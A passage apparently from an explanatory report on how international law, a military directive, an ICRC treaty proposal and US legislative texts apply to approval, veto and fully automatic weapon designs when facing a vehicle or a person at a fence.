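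**The vehicle** is harder because the directive's exception refers to "materiel" targets without specifying whether they include crewed vehicles. An enemy tank is plainly military equipment, but it has people inside. A family car that may contain a bomb fits the term poorly, even though the attack would be time-critical. If the exception doesn't apply, a veto design needs senior review, and the directive gives no guidance on how the reviewers should decide.

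International law doesn't settle the matter either. When in doubt, the army must presume that the people in an unidentified car are civilians, and drivers often fail to obey signals for harmless reasons. A veto design might be lawful on a road that only enemy armor uses. On an ordinary road, the army would have to show that waiting for an operator's approval was not feasible. It might occasionally be able to, because a fast car can reach the fence before the warnings are over. But an automatic gun there would have to tell a bomber from a frightened family by itself, which no known system can do.

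The ICRC's proposed treaty would allow autonomous weapons to attack the tank but not the car, because only the tank is a military objective by nature.

Current rules don't fully settle the wartime case of the person at the fence. An approval design satisfies the law if the operator really tries to verify the target. For a veto design, the directive requires senior review but doesn't require the reviewers to refuse. The legality of this design depends on whether a commander's judgment at dusk can cover a person who arrives at 3 a.m., and states have not agreed on that. Since the person is on foot, though, the turret's owners would struggle to explain why they couldn't wait for the operator's answer. An automatic turret has the same problem, and it also has no operator to notice if the person has been wounded or is surrendering.

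The Senate committee's text would leave that row of the table unchanged, and Schiff's bill would tighten it mainly when the link fails. The ICRC's treaty would change both unsettled answers to "no."

Under the policing rules that apply in peacetime, the lawfulness of a shot depends more on the threat than on the design of the system. An operator who approved a shot at someone merely walking toward the fence would be acting as unlawfully as a commander who let the timer expire and the system fire.
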